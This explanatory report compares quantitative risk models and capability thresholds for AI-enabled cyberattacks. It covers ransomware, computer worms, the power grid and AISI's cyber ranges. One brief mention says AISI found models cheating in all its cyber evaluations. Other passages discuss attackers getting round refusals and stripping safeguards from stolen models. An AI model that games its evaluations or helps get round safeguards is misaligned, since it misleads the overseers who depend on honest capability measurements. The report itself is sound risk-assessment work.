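The old estimates still have some use, since the experts had already considered an AI that could do nearly all the tasks. In the ransomware scenario, saturating Cybench alone would raise the rough total from $258 million to about $277 million, while saturating BountyBench alone would raise it to about $544 million. Cybench has less effect because SaferAI linked it to the later steps of an attack and to the losses, where the simulated experts expected AI to help less. It linked BountyBench to the number of groups, the number of attempts and the early steps.

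The estimates tied to Cybench have reached their upper limit, so OpenAI's Astra, which found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser, gets the same values for those factors as an AI that has only just mastered the contest tasks. Risk modelers could add a harder benchmark, but experts would then have to re-estimate every affected factor, and a study with human experts takes weeks or months. Simulated experts are much faster, which is one reason SaferAI is interested in them, but so far they have produced far lower estimates of harm than human experts.

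### Berkeley's alternative

SaferAI found the largest uplift from the AI of 2025 in a phishing scenario, which its benchmarks fit poorly. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, January 2026), from the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, also uses phishing as the case study for its approach. It argues that developers' thresholds often depend only on benchmarks or narrow scenarios and have little connection to evidence about real threats. It calls for quantitative thresholds, so that people can tell when a model is getting close to one.

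In its 2025 recommendations on intolerable AI risk, the group argued that capability tests are not enough, and that thresholds outsiders can verify need to account for a range of threats and the harm each could cause. The 2026 paper offers a way to do this with a Bayesian network. This is a diagram of linked events or conditions, called nodes, in which the probability of each node depends on the nodes that feed into it. Evidence about one node also changes the probabilities of the nodes connected to it.

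In an invented example, an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that a new AI makes phishing messages much more convincing. If it does, 10% of attempts will succeed, and otherwise 4% will, so the overall chance of success is

0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 4% = 5.8%

Then a trial finds that people fall for the AI's messages far more often than for ordinary ones. The analyst believes such a result has an 80% chance of occurring if the AI really is much more convincing, and a 20% chance if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is much more convincing rises to

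(0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 63%

and the overall chance of success rises to about 7.8%. The network can also include a node for defences. If 60% of organisations install a filter that stops half of the attacks that would have succeeded, the chance falls to about 5.5%, slightly below where it started.

SaferAI also uses a Bayesian network, but differently from Jackson and colleagues. SaferAI's network runs in one direction, from benchmark scores to losses. Murray and colleagues say they simplified it too much to answer other questions, such as how likely one step of an attack is to succeed given that another has. Jackson and colleagues want to keep updating their network as many kinds of evidence come in, including attacks by test teams and studies of real threats, whereas SaferAI currently ties each factor to one benchmark.

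SaferAI's model includes defences only implicitly, in the chance that each step succeeds, and those defences do not improve when attackers get better AI. The Berkeley case study, by contrast, looks at how both attackers and defenders use AI in phishing.

The Berkeley paper is less complete as a basis for decisions. It deliberately proposes no definitive threshold, and someone would still have to supply probabilities for every link in the network. SaferAI's experts found it hard to estimate even ten quantities for one attack. Adding defences and more kinds of evidence would make the network more realistic but also require more of these estimates.

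### The objections and SaferAI's replies

A critic could say that the $103 million figure looks like a measurement but is the product of many guesses. SaferAI replies that qualitative terms such as "significant" are much harder to prove wrong. Once the numbers are public, other experts can identify which estimates they dispute. For example, readers can see that the baseline assumes 200 attempts a year, although two of its three sources suggested more. In a small test of the review process, Murray and colleagues secretly altered three of the twelve probabilities they sent to an expert, who objected to all three.

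For now, they advise against basing decisions on the exact figures and recommend using the models for comparisons, such as where defenders should focus. This advice addresses the criticism of false precision, but it is less useful for setting a threshold, which requires an exact figure.

They also point out that nuclear power and aviation took decades to develop their quantitative methods. The landmark in nuclear power was the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which multiplied probabilities along chains of failures, much as SaferAI does. An official review in 1978 found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty but that the approach was sound, and regulators later came to rely on it. The precedent is a good reason to publish early estimates and let others correct them. But reactor engineers had failure records for pumps and valves, while cyber risk models have to account for criminals,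 who look for ways around new safety systems.

Another objection is that the factors in the calculation may not be independent. For the nine steps of the attack, SaferAI dealt with this by asking its experts for the chance that each step succeeds once the previous one has. The calculation handles the links between the other factors less well. More people will probably attempt an attack that has become easier, but the calculation doesn't increase the number of groups when the chance of success rises. The researchers acknowledge this and leave it for future work. The calculation also counts an attack as harmless if any step fails, although a group that steals data but fails to lock the files can still do damage.

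Defenders will adapt as well, but the researchers left this out because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster. They say that others can add it to the models. A defence that halved the success rate of any one step would halve the total loss, reducing the $590 million in the table to $295 million. The models also assume that attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous abilities. SaferAI's reason is that people still get around safeguards, but the assumption means that a developer cannot use the current figures to show how much its safeguards help.

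The method works poorly for new kinds of attack and attacker. If a type of attack does not happen today, its baseline is zero, and any percentage increase leaves it at zero. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent in 2025 to extort 17 organisations in a single month. A ten-person group in SaferAI's baseline succeeds about 13 times a year. The comparison is loose, because the criminal threatened to release stolen data while SaferAI's groups also lock files, and because extreme cases attract more attention. Still, a model of skilled ten-person groups would not have counted this person. SaferAI also recommends modelling rare disasters separately, and researchers at GovAI have modelled one candidate, a self-spreading computer worm.

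Finally, nobody has been able to check the predictions against real outcomes. SaferAI hopes to register predictions before uplift trials and compare them with the results. One of its models predicts that each ransomware group will carry out substantially more attacks once AI saturates BountyBench, and the researchers think security companies could see the change. They admit that the change would be hard to attribute to AI, because AI and cybercrime are both changing quickly. Ordinary variation could also easily hide a 50% increase caused by AI. In the surveys SaferAI used, the average cost of recovering from a ransomware attack rose from $1.82 million in 2023 to $2.73 million in 2024, then fell to $1.53 million in 2025.

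## A risk model for one capability: AI that helps build computer worms

A major attack by a computer worm is one of the rare disasters that SaferAI's method does not cover. A worm is malicious software that spreads from computer to computer by itself. Halstead and Righetti (2026) model such an attack for GovAI in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, considering worms that also encrypt, corrupt or wipe the data on the machines they reach. They start with a possible capability threshold and ask how much harm would follow if AI reached it.

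The candidate threshold would be met if a study found that, with access to frontier AI, 25% of moderately skilled hackers working alone can develop an "elite exploit" in three months of full-time effort. An elite exploit works against software on more than 10 million machines, gives the attacker extensive control, and needs no action by the victim. A moderately skilled hacker here is a professional who could spend a few weeks and up to $10,000 on an operation. There are perhaps 10,000 to 100,000 of them worldwide. By default, the scenario assumes that anyone can download the AI model and that it has no safeguards.

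### Why the exploit looks like the bottleneck

Between 1998 and 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms, some of which infected tens of millions of computers. Software companies then improved email filtering and began issuing regular security fixes, and major worms became rare. The dataset that Halstead and Righetti use contains only two after 2009, WannaCry and NotPetya. In April 2017, a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked powerful exploits stolen from the US National Security Agency. North Korea used one of them in WannaCry a month later, and Russia used two in NotPetya the month after that.

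Halstead and Righetti treat the leak as a natural experiment. Elite exploits suddenly became available, and two major worms followed within weeks. The price of these exploits is also evidence that they are scarce. Brokers pay $1 million to $7 million for one, and the price would be lower if tens of thousands of individual hackers could make them.

NotPetya caused about $10 billion in damage. This estimate relies mainly on an academic study, which found losses of $1.8 billion at eight companies and $7.3 billion among businesses that depended on them. The evidence on WannaCry is weaker and suggests damage of $1 billion to $4 billion. Both attacks could have been much worse, since a researcher stopped most of WannaCry's damage after seven hours and Russia had aimed NotPetya at Ukraine. Halstead and Righetti think worst-case versions could have cost around $100 billion in 2017. They use $150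 billion as a rough upper limit for a worm today, because better security makes such attacks harder.

Two cases are limited evidence, and Russia, and perhaps North Korea, may already have had elite exploits but saved them for spying. The leak would then have let them use such an exploit in a worm with less loss to their spying, without giving either country a new ability. Also, no lone hacker released a comparable worm, although anyone could download the leaked tools, and even North Korea's programmers made serious errors. The other steps must therefore be fairly hard too, at least in the few months before most users had installed the fix.

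### From capability to expected damage

The risk model divides attackers into five types, from hobbyists to the leading cyber powers. For each type, the chance of an attack in a given year is

*p* = chance that they can build the worm × chance that at least one of them would release it

Expected damage combines the five types:

expected damage = [1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)(1 − *p*₄)(1 − *p*₅)] × damage from one worm

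The expression in square brackets is the chance that at least one type attacks. The model covers only the first major worm of the year, because that attack would change the risk of later ones. Defenders might improve their security, or other hackers might copy the attack.

Halstead and Righetti conclude that AI at the threshold would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year in expected damage. Under their median estimates, expected damage also depends heavily on the steps after the exploit. The table below uses $40 billion for the damage from one worm, a round figure within their range. In the last three rows, AI raises the moderately skilled hackers' chance of making an elite exploit from 0.1% to 25%, and the estimates for all other attackers stay the same.

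| Moderately skilled hackers' chance of completing the other steps | Yearly chance of an attack | Expected damage | Added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8%, without AI | 4.2% | $1.7 billion | – |
| 8% | 5.8% | $2.3 billion | $0.6 billion |
| 50% | 14.4% | $5.8 billion | $4.1 billion |
| 100% | 24.6% | $9.8 billion | $8.1 billion |

If AI helps only with the exploit, it adds $0.6 billion in damage, because the other steps then become the bottleneck. Halstead and Righetti acknowledge this possibility, but they think an AI that can develop elite exploits would probably help with the other steps too, since both tasks depend on general coding ability. A developer that tested only exploit development would not know which row applied, and the added damage differs more than tenfold between the rows.

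The model also treats all attackers of one type as equally capable, so "25% of hackers can do it" becomes a 25% chance that all of them can. In reality, ability varies, and among tens of thousands of people, someone is more likely to be both able and willing than the model implies. For example, an 85% chance of at least one willing hacker implies about two willing hackers on average. If 2% of hackers can complete every step, the chance that at least one willing hacker can is nearly 4%, compared with 1.7% in the model. Halstead and Righetti say that, in retrospect, it might have been better to use a separate figure for the number of attackers.

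### Agreement on scale, disagreement about the attackers

GovAI ran a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute before Anthropic developed Claude Mythos. Thirteen superforecasters and eight cybersecurity experts answered the first wave in July and August 2025. The estimates below come from the second wave, in December and January, when thirteen superforecasters but only four experts took part. Each cell gives the medians in the order authors / experts / superforecasters.

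| Type of attacker | At least one would release a worm if able | Can develop an elite exploit without further AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | 99% / 90% / 99% | 0% / 0% / 0% |
| Lone professional | 85% / 85% / 99% | 0.1% / 0% / 0.5% |
| Team of 10 experienced hackers | 4% / 60% / 90% | 6% / 1% / 25% |
| State with a team of 100 | 4% / 57% / 18% | 33% / 27% / 70% |
| State with a team of 1,000 | 3% / 35% / 5% | 95% / 94% / 95% |

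The authors, superforecasters and experts all agree that the people most willing to release a worm are the least able to build one, which is why an AI that makes building one easier could be so dangerous. They disagree widely about organised groups and states. Multiplying their median estimates, including those for the remaining steps, gives the yearly chance of an attack without AI progress: 4% for the authors, 26% for the superforecasters and 38% for the experts. There have been two such worms since 2009, which implies a yearly chance of about 13%.

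As Halstead and Righetti say, the three groups broadly agree on the order of magnitude, but estimates that differ by a factor of nine could still fall on opposite sides of many risk thresholds. The groups' estimates are also not fully independent. Survey respondents had read a shortened draft of the report that left out Halstead and Righetti's estimates, and the two moved some of their own figures towards the survey's where the evidence was ambiguous.

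The disagreement about attackers also matters for policy. By the experts' estimates, most of the existing risk comes from leading states, which can already build worms. Keeping a powerful AI model away from lone hackers would do little to reduce that part of the risk.

### Asking for the total directly

The survey also asked for an estimate of the overall risk without breaking it into parts. If a risk model leaves out a route to harm, its results will also omit the risk from that route. People who estimate the total directly can allow for anything they think the model missed.

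| Median estimate for 2026 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage, with AI at the threshold | 41% (3.5 times the baseline) | 15% (3 times) |
| Expected damage from all such worms, baseline | $15 billion | $10 billion |
| Expected damage with AI at the threshold | $67 billion | $33 billion |

All of these answers imply a three- to fivefold increase in risk, but the dollar amounts fit the risk model less well. The direct estimates imply that AI would add $23 billion to $52 billion a year, far more than the model's $1 billion to $10 billion. Part of the gap exists because the direct estimates cover all attacks in a year, not only the first. Halstead and Righetti also find the respondents' baselines implausibly high. Large data-damaging worms have cost about $1 billion a year on average since 2009. A fourfold increase from that level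 would add $3 billion, which is within the model's range.

Halstead and Righetti do not decide how much added damage is acceptable. They point out that California's law uses $1 billion as its measure of catastrophe, while OpenAI tracks capabilities that could cause more than $100 billion in damage. They conclude that developers have good reason to test for this ability and consider safeguards if a model has it.

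### Safeguards, a head start and the time window

Respondents compared unrestricted downloads with two other policies. Under the first, the developer keeps the model on its own servers, trains it to refuse dangerous requests and adds protections against bypassing the refusals. Under the second, the developer gives vetted defenders unrestricted access for four months, then lets anyone download the model.

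The median expert and the median superforecaster thought that either policy would reduce the risk of a $10 billion worm, but individuals disagreed widely about how much. Respondents expected refusals to stop mainly less skilled attackers. Many worried that stronger groups would steal the model, remove its safeguards and sell exploits to others. Several doubted that the four-month head start would be long enough to find and fix so many flaws. Some thought the later public release would cancel much of the benefit.

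AI can help defenders find flaws and write fixes, but users still have to install the fixes. Halstead and Righetti think it plausible that, for popular software, 90% of fixes are in place within two weeks to three months. They therefore expect the added danger to be greatest soon after an AI model's release. After about six to twelve months, defenders should start to benefit more, as companies replace old software with versions they have checked with AI before release.

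In an appendix, they argue that developers designing capability thresholds should count expected costs over around 6 to 12 months, partly because of the timing of software updates. They add that there may be other reasons, unrelated to the balance between attackers and defenders. For example, if competitors reach the same ability within a year, restricting one model prevents little harm after that.

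Suppose a model adds $6 billion of expected damage in its first year, then saves $3 billion in each later year by making software safer. Over one year it costs $6 billion, over three years it breaks even, and over five it saves $6 billion. A developer that counts five years might decide the model needs no restrictions, even though restricting it for a few months could prevent much of the early damage without losing the later savings. A one-year window shows the early damage before later savings offset it, but it suits downloadable models less well because nobody can withdraw them after release.

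### How the forecasts aged

The first survey wave also asked when AI would reach the threshold. The worm report's summary gives median forecasts of 2031 for experts and 2029 for superforecasters, but its main text gives 2032 and 2030. By the time the report came out in July 2026, Anthropic had announced Mythos, which was far better than earlier models at developing exploits. Halstead and Righetti wrote that the forecasts "now appear conservative".

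They did not consider the threshold met, because Anthropic had not publicly released a version of Mythos without strong cyber safeguards. But they found it hard to rule out that a downloadable version without those safeguards would meet it. Their judgment depends partly on who has access to the model. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know what people could do with it if the safeguards failed.

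The evidence has become stronger since July. In OpenAI's tests, Astra made working exploits for previously unknown flaws in hardened software. The tests do not measure how many moderately skilled hackers would succeed with Astra's help, but users need less skill when a model can do more alone. A forecast of 2029 or 2031 now looks years too late, much like the forecasts of when AI would match expert virologists.

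This threshold excludes worms that rewrite themselves after release, which Halstead and Righetti say might justify a different and possibly earlier threshold. Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* reports that researchers have already built a prototype AI worm in an isolated virtual environment, and that it learns as it spreads.

### The power grid: a catastrophe without a clear threshold

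Matthew van der Merwe reached a different conclusion about power grid attacks in GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, also from July 2026. He estimates that an attack would have to leave about 100 million people without power for roughly a week to cause $100 billion in damage. That is about 10,000 times more disruption than any recorded cyberattack on a grid.

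He examined two routes to such a blackout and found no single technical bottleneck on either. Attackers would have to coordinate many different skills against dozens to hundreds of targets. No single test result would therefore show that such a blackout had become feasible, although success with elite exploits might show this for worms.

An AI that enabled low-skilled people to do all this would probably pose more serious risks in other areas first. The most capable states may already be able to do it, but fear of retaliation deters them outside wartime, so it is unclear how much AI help would increase the risk from them. Van der Merwe concludes that the $100 billion scenario is a poor trigger for costly safeguards designed specifically for it. Attacks causing $10 billion in damage appear much easier, so a threshold based on them might be more useful.

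This argument works only if developers have thresholds for the other dangers that would appear first, and Anthropic has none for cyber. The lack of a precedent is also less reassuring if AI systems can coordinate large operations themselves, because coordination is the main obstacle in van der Merwe's analysis.

### Set against ordinary cybercrime

Even a multibillion-dollar worm is small compared with the total cost of cybercrime. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Halstead told Transformer, in *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped*, that past damage from cyberattacks did not seem very large "in the grand scheme of things", citing NotPetya's $10 billion.

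They reviewed 27 earlier estimates, which ranged from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars, and made their own estimate from three sources. A US survey of individuals and a UK survey of businesses, both scaled up to the whole world, give about $200 billion each. Spending on defence adds $100 billion. The total includes online fraud as well as hacking, but leaves out harder-to-measure losses such as stolen intellectual property.

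The baseline determines how large an increase would reach a given limit on added damage:

| Added damage per year | If cybercrime costs $100 billion | If it costs $500 billion | If it costs $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| $10 billion | 10% | 2% | 1% |
| $100 billion | 100% | 20% | 10% |

At the central estimate, the $1 billion to $10 billion that AI-assisted worms might add equals a rise of only 0.2% to 2% in ordinary cybercrime. A framework for single catastrophes would cover the worm but could miss a 20% rise in cybercrime spread over millions of smaller crimes, even though that rise would cost $100 billion.

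Nobody could reliably detect such a rise in the available data, because victims often do not report crimes and definitions vary between surveys. Lukosiute and colleagues therefore suggest watching for more direct signs that criminals are using AI, such as AI-written code in malicious software and discussions of AI tools on criminal forums.

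## A proposed common minimum for cyber capability

Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum for cyber risk under which a developer would have to strengthen its safeguards once its model could take over a particular simulated company network from start to finish, without human help. This trigger does not depend on crime statistics, which are too coarse to show when an AI model has become dangerous.

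### The simulated network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built the network, which it calls The Last Ones. It has about 20 machines in four sections, and a full takeover takes 32 steps. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The AI model starts with a connection to the network but no passwords, and has to reach a protected database. Unlike Cybench's contest puzzles, which test one skill at a time, this test requires a model to carry out a long plan in which the steps build on one another.

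The network is easier to attack than a well-run real one. AISI planted a chain of weaknesses in it, so there is always a way through. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the network has no defenders or common defensive software, and a model is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. When a model first completed the range, AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks to which someone had already gained access.

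Results also depend on how much computing the testers allow, measured in tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. Anterola and colleagues report that when Folkerts and colleagues tested models on the range in early 2026, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off.

A tight token limit can hide an ability. AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens per task on a separate set of shorter hacking tasks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time under that limit, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed it.

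An attacker has no reason to stop at 100 million tokens. A run of that size cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, so ten times as many tokens would cost about $850. With DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker model that anyone can download, 100 million tokens cost about $1.19, so $85 would buy around 7 billion.

### The rule and its ladder

Anterola and colleagues fix the token budget at 100 million so that testers can compare models. Testers would also have to use the same supporting software each time and declare the number of runs in advance. The rule takes effect when a model's rate of complete takeovers is "distinguishable from zero".

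They prefer this to a cut-off such as a 5% success rate, because someone would have to defend the choice of 5%. No model had completed the range before 2026, so they regard the first completions as a clear change in ability. They rejected Cybench because it was saturated, and they use BountyBench only as supporting evidence because it covers a single phase of an attack.

Completing this range is the lowest level in a planned series. Higher levels would cover AI that finds unknown flaws by itself and AI that breaks into hardened networks from start to finish, but the proposal gives no pass mark for either. To test whether AI can find and exploit real flaws, Anterola and colleagues suggest CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks on which they give the best result as about 20%. However, three months before the proposal came out, Anthropic reported a score of 83% on the full set in its April system card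 for Claude Mythos Preview, so that level may already need a harder test.

### Two releases in April 2026

Anterola and colleagues use two models to illustrate the need for a common minimum. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It was the first model to complete all 32 steps of The Last Ones, which it did in 3 of 10 runs. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. According to The Decoder, it completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 runs.

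OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High for cyber risk, which required safeguards, and launched a trusted access programme. Anthropic had no cyber threshold, so no result on the range could trigger one. Anterola and colleagues argue that the companies responded differently to similar abilities because only one had made a formal commitment.

They compare GPT-5.5's 2 completed runs with 6 for Mythos Preview, but those figures come from different rounds of testing. AISI later received a newer version of Mythos Preview and reported new results for both models:

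| Completed runs | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| First reports, April | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Later report, May | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 (newer version) |

Within each round, the gap was one run in April and three in May. Ten runs per model are too few to make much of either gap. Even a split of 2 to 6 could easily be chance, since two equally capable models that completed 8 of 20 runs between them would split at least that unevenly about 17% of the time.

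Anthropic restricted its model more tightly than OpenAI did. It did not release Mythos Preview to the general public, but offered it through Project Glasswing to a limited number of partners that maintain important software, for cybersecurity work only. Automated monitors looked for misuse, such as building computer worms, but did not block requests, so that the partners could work freely. Before letting staff use an early version widely, Anthropic spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage the company's own systems.

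Anthropic wrote that its decision against general release "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The episode is therefore weaker evidence for a common minimum than Anterola and colleagues suggest. Their rule would have required both companies to have stronger safeguards, which both already had. But it would have made Anthropic's response predictable, whereas under its own policy the company could have offered the model to everyone without crossing any cyber threshold.

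Sceptics argue, according to the research group Epoch AI, that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet its public launch did not lead to a catastrophe. This is some evidence that a model of this ability does not cause immediate disaster when the public can use it with safeguards, but it is weak evidence about the same model without them.

### One success is always enough

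Anterola and colleagues added a statistical condition so that the rule would not depend on a single lucky run. The condition uses the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard range of true success rates compatible with a small number of trials. The rule applies when the lower end of the interval is above zero.

This condition has no effect. For a 95% interval, the lower end is the success rate *p* at which a result at least as good as the observed one would occur only 2.5% of the time. With one success in 10 runs, it is the solution of

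1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.025

which gives *p* ≈ 0.25%. With two successes, the equation is

1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰ − 10*p*(1 − *p*)⁹ = 0.025

and *p* ≈ 2.5%. If the true rate were zero, even one success would be impossible. A single success therefore always puts the lower end above zero, whether the testers make 10 runs or 10,000.

| Completed runs out of 10 | 95% range for the true rate | Does the rule apply? |
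|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 31% | No |
| 1 | 0.25% to 45% | Yes |
| 2 | 2.5% to 56% | Yes |
| 6 | 26% to 88% | Yes |

Acting on one success is still defensible. A model is very unlikely to complete 32 dependent steps by luck, so one genuine completion shows the model has the ability. Testers would have to check that the completion was genuine, because AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its cyber evaluations.

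The number of runs is a bigger problem, because the proposal leaves it open. This table gives the chance that a model completes at least one run and so triggers the rule:

| True completion rate | 5 runs | 10 runs | 50 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 39% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 92% |
| 20% | 67% | 89% | Over 99% |

A developer hoping to stay under the minimum could declare five runs, but even ten failures in a row are compatible with a success rate as high as 31%. Anterola and colleagues list models that failed all 10 or 15 of their runs as having a success rate below 5%, but it would take 72 failures in a row to rule out a rate of 5%. At Opus 4.6's price, 72 runs would cost about $6,000, which a frontier developer could easily afford.

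The confidence interval would matter if its lower end had to exceed a positive rate. For example, a lower end above 5% would require at least three completed runs out of ten. GPT-5.5 would have fallen short of that in April and met it in May. But someone would then have to defend the choice of 5%, and Anterola and colleagues wanted to avoid that argument.

### An estimate of $67.9 billion a year

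They also estimate how much harm a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add if the public could use it. They start with the $500 billion estimate of yearly cybercrime and divide it among ten kinds of attack, grouped by the attacker's skill. For each kind,

added harm = existing attempts × proportional increase in attempts × success rate of the extra attempts × harm per success

For ransomware and similar attacks on large companies, this gives 50,000 × 10% × 60% × $4 million = $12 billion. The totals by skill level are as follows.

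| Attackers | Harm without AI | Added by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1: low-skill phishing and common malicious software | $120 billion | $26.4 billion |
| Level 2: business email fraud, ransomware against smaller firms | $140 billion | $23.25 billion |
| Level 3: ransomware and data theft at large companies | $150 billion | $18 billion |
| Levels 4 and 5: the most skilled groups and states | $90 billion | $0.25 billion |
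| Total | $500 billion | $67.9 billion |

The two lowest levels account for 73% of the added harm. They consist mostly of crimes that need little skill, whereas the test measures whether a model can carry out a long, complex intrusion.

Only the $500 billion total and the test results come from outside sources. Anterola and colleagues chose the other inputs, including how to divide the total among the attacks, how many more attempts AI would cause and how often those attempts would succeed. They describe these as illustrative values that should not guide release decisions without independent validation.

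Some of the values look implausible. The division, which was adjusted to add up to $500 billion, assigns $155 billion a year to ransomware and related attacks on companies. In SaferAI's ransomware scenario, the total loss is about five times the ransom. Applying that ratio to worldwide ransom payments suggests total losses of only about $4 billion. The division also implies that, even without AI, about seven attacks a year would cost at least $3 billion each.

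The estimate sets the benefits of AI for defenders at zero. Anterola and colleagues calculated that the total would fall to $43.1 billion if defenders' AI cancelled half of the added harm at the two lowest levels, and to about $18 billion if it cancelled all of that harm.

They call the $67.9 billion an upper bound because they leave out defence. But the calculation also leaves out the help AI could give criminals who are already active. It assumes, for example, that extra phishing attempts made with AI succeed 12% of the time, compared with 10% for existing ones. If existing attackers at the three lowest levels used the same model and matched the newcomers' success rates, the total would rise by $96.5 billion to about $164 billion.

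The result on the range barely changes the estimate. It affects only two of the ten kinds of attack, where a 60% completion rate on an undefended practice network becomes a 60% success rate against real companies. With 2 completed runs out of 10, the total is $55.9 billion. With none, it is still $49.9 billion. (Another calculation in the paper, which multiplies the chances of success at each step of an attack, gives 8.4% in place of the 60%. Anterola and colleagues leave the discrepancy open.)

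Anterola and colleagues compare the $67.9 billion total with the $1 billion figure in California's and New York's laws. The laws' figure is for a single incident, while the total covers a year and is made up largely of smaller crimes. The researchers acknowledge this mismatch and use the $1 billion only as a rough reference, but the mismatch greatly affects the verdict. The yearly total is 68 times the reference, while the same table implies that AI would add an incident costing more than $1 billion only about once every 380 years.

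### Who gets access

The proposal treats how a developer makes a model available, called the release condition, as part of the risk. Anterola and colleagues give each condition an exposure figure, the added harm compared with ordinary public access.

| Release condition | Exposure | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download the model | 200% | $135.8 billion |
| Public access through the developer's servers | 100% | $67.9 billion |
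| Public access with safety filters | 45% to 60% | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers only | 0.1% to 9% | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use only | Almost 0% | Under $0.01 billion |

The ranges reflect the attacker's skill. Vetting would exclude almost all low-skill criminals, but a state could pose as a legitimate customer or use a front company.

Keeping the added harm below $1 billion would require cutting exposure to about 1.5% of the public level (1 ÷ 67.9). The limit would be about 7% if cybercrime costs $100 billion a year, the lowest value in the estimate's 90% range, and about 0.7% if it costs $1 trillion.

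The exposure figures are also the authors' guesses, and vetted access passes only because those figures are so low. If vetting left 2% of the exposure to attackers at the two lowest levels, instead of 0.1% to 0.5%, those attackers alone would cause about $1 billion in added harm. An auditor would need to know how many criminals get through identity checks, how often they defeat the model's refusals and how often the developer's monitoring misses them. Much of this information may not be public.

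Anterola and colleagues write that their trigger, the first completed run, does not rest on the harm estimate and would stand if the figures changed. The estimate would support a much lower threshold, because even a model that fails every run has an estimated harm 50 times the $1 billion reference. Koessler and colleagues had recommended basing thresholds on a limit on harm, but the proposed threshold is based on what the latest models could do.

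The risk model is more useful for choosing between release conditions. In its figures, going from 2 completed runs to 6 raises the added harm by about a fifth, while restricting access to vetted customers removes more than 99% of it. The exact reduction is a guess, but who can use an AI model probably matters more than a few extra completed runs. The risk model also shows which safeguards need to be measured before anyone could trust the result.

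### A harder network and OpenAI's Critical rating

In December 2026, AISI published results from a much harder network called Zero Energy, which it had spent five months building. The network simulates a company that does sensitive research, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route in. AISI gave the models the goal of gaining administrative control of the research section and no other guidance, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

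OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, and an unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A typical run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours, cost $168 and used 73.1 million tokens, so it would have fit within the 100 million tokens that Anterola and colleagues allow for the easier network. These results are much less uncertain than those from April, since 12 successes in 12 runs give a 95% range of 74% to 100% for the true success rate.

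Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to beat the network. AISI had repeatedly raised its forecasts of AI's cyber abilities during the year, but progress was still faster than it predicted.

The test had important limits. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, and although the network had automated protection, no security team was watching it. One standard Windows protection was off for technical reasons. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes the researchers as saying that the models unintentionally began from "a position of assumed compromise". The results are therefore strong evidence of what the models can do once inside a network, but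 weaker evidence that they can get in.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the network's design, cautioned that the results did not prove AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation. It also said the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

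CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* reports that AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's view that both models meet its Critical threshold. A model can meet that threshold in either of two ways. OpenAI's own tests of Astra mainly concerned the first, which is finding and exploiting unknown flaws. Zero Energy is better evidence for the second, which is planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given a general goal.

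Another evaluator, Irregular, reached a more cautious conclusion. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model consistently discovered and exploited serious flaws and could pose meaningful risk to real systems, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Both findings can be right, because the evaluators tested different targets and OpenAI's threshold does not specify how well defended a "hardened" target must be. A common minimum would avoid this ambiguity if it were based on a particular network rather than on the word "hardened".

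Despite the Critical rating, OpenAI planned to extend GPT-6 Astra to paying ChatGPT users and developers within days of first releasing it to a limited set of organisations. The company relied on safeguards rather than narrow access. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to bypass those safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for prohibited cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also applied stricter limits to accounts it considered higher risk.

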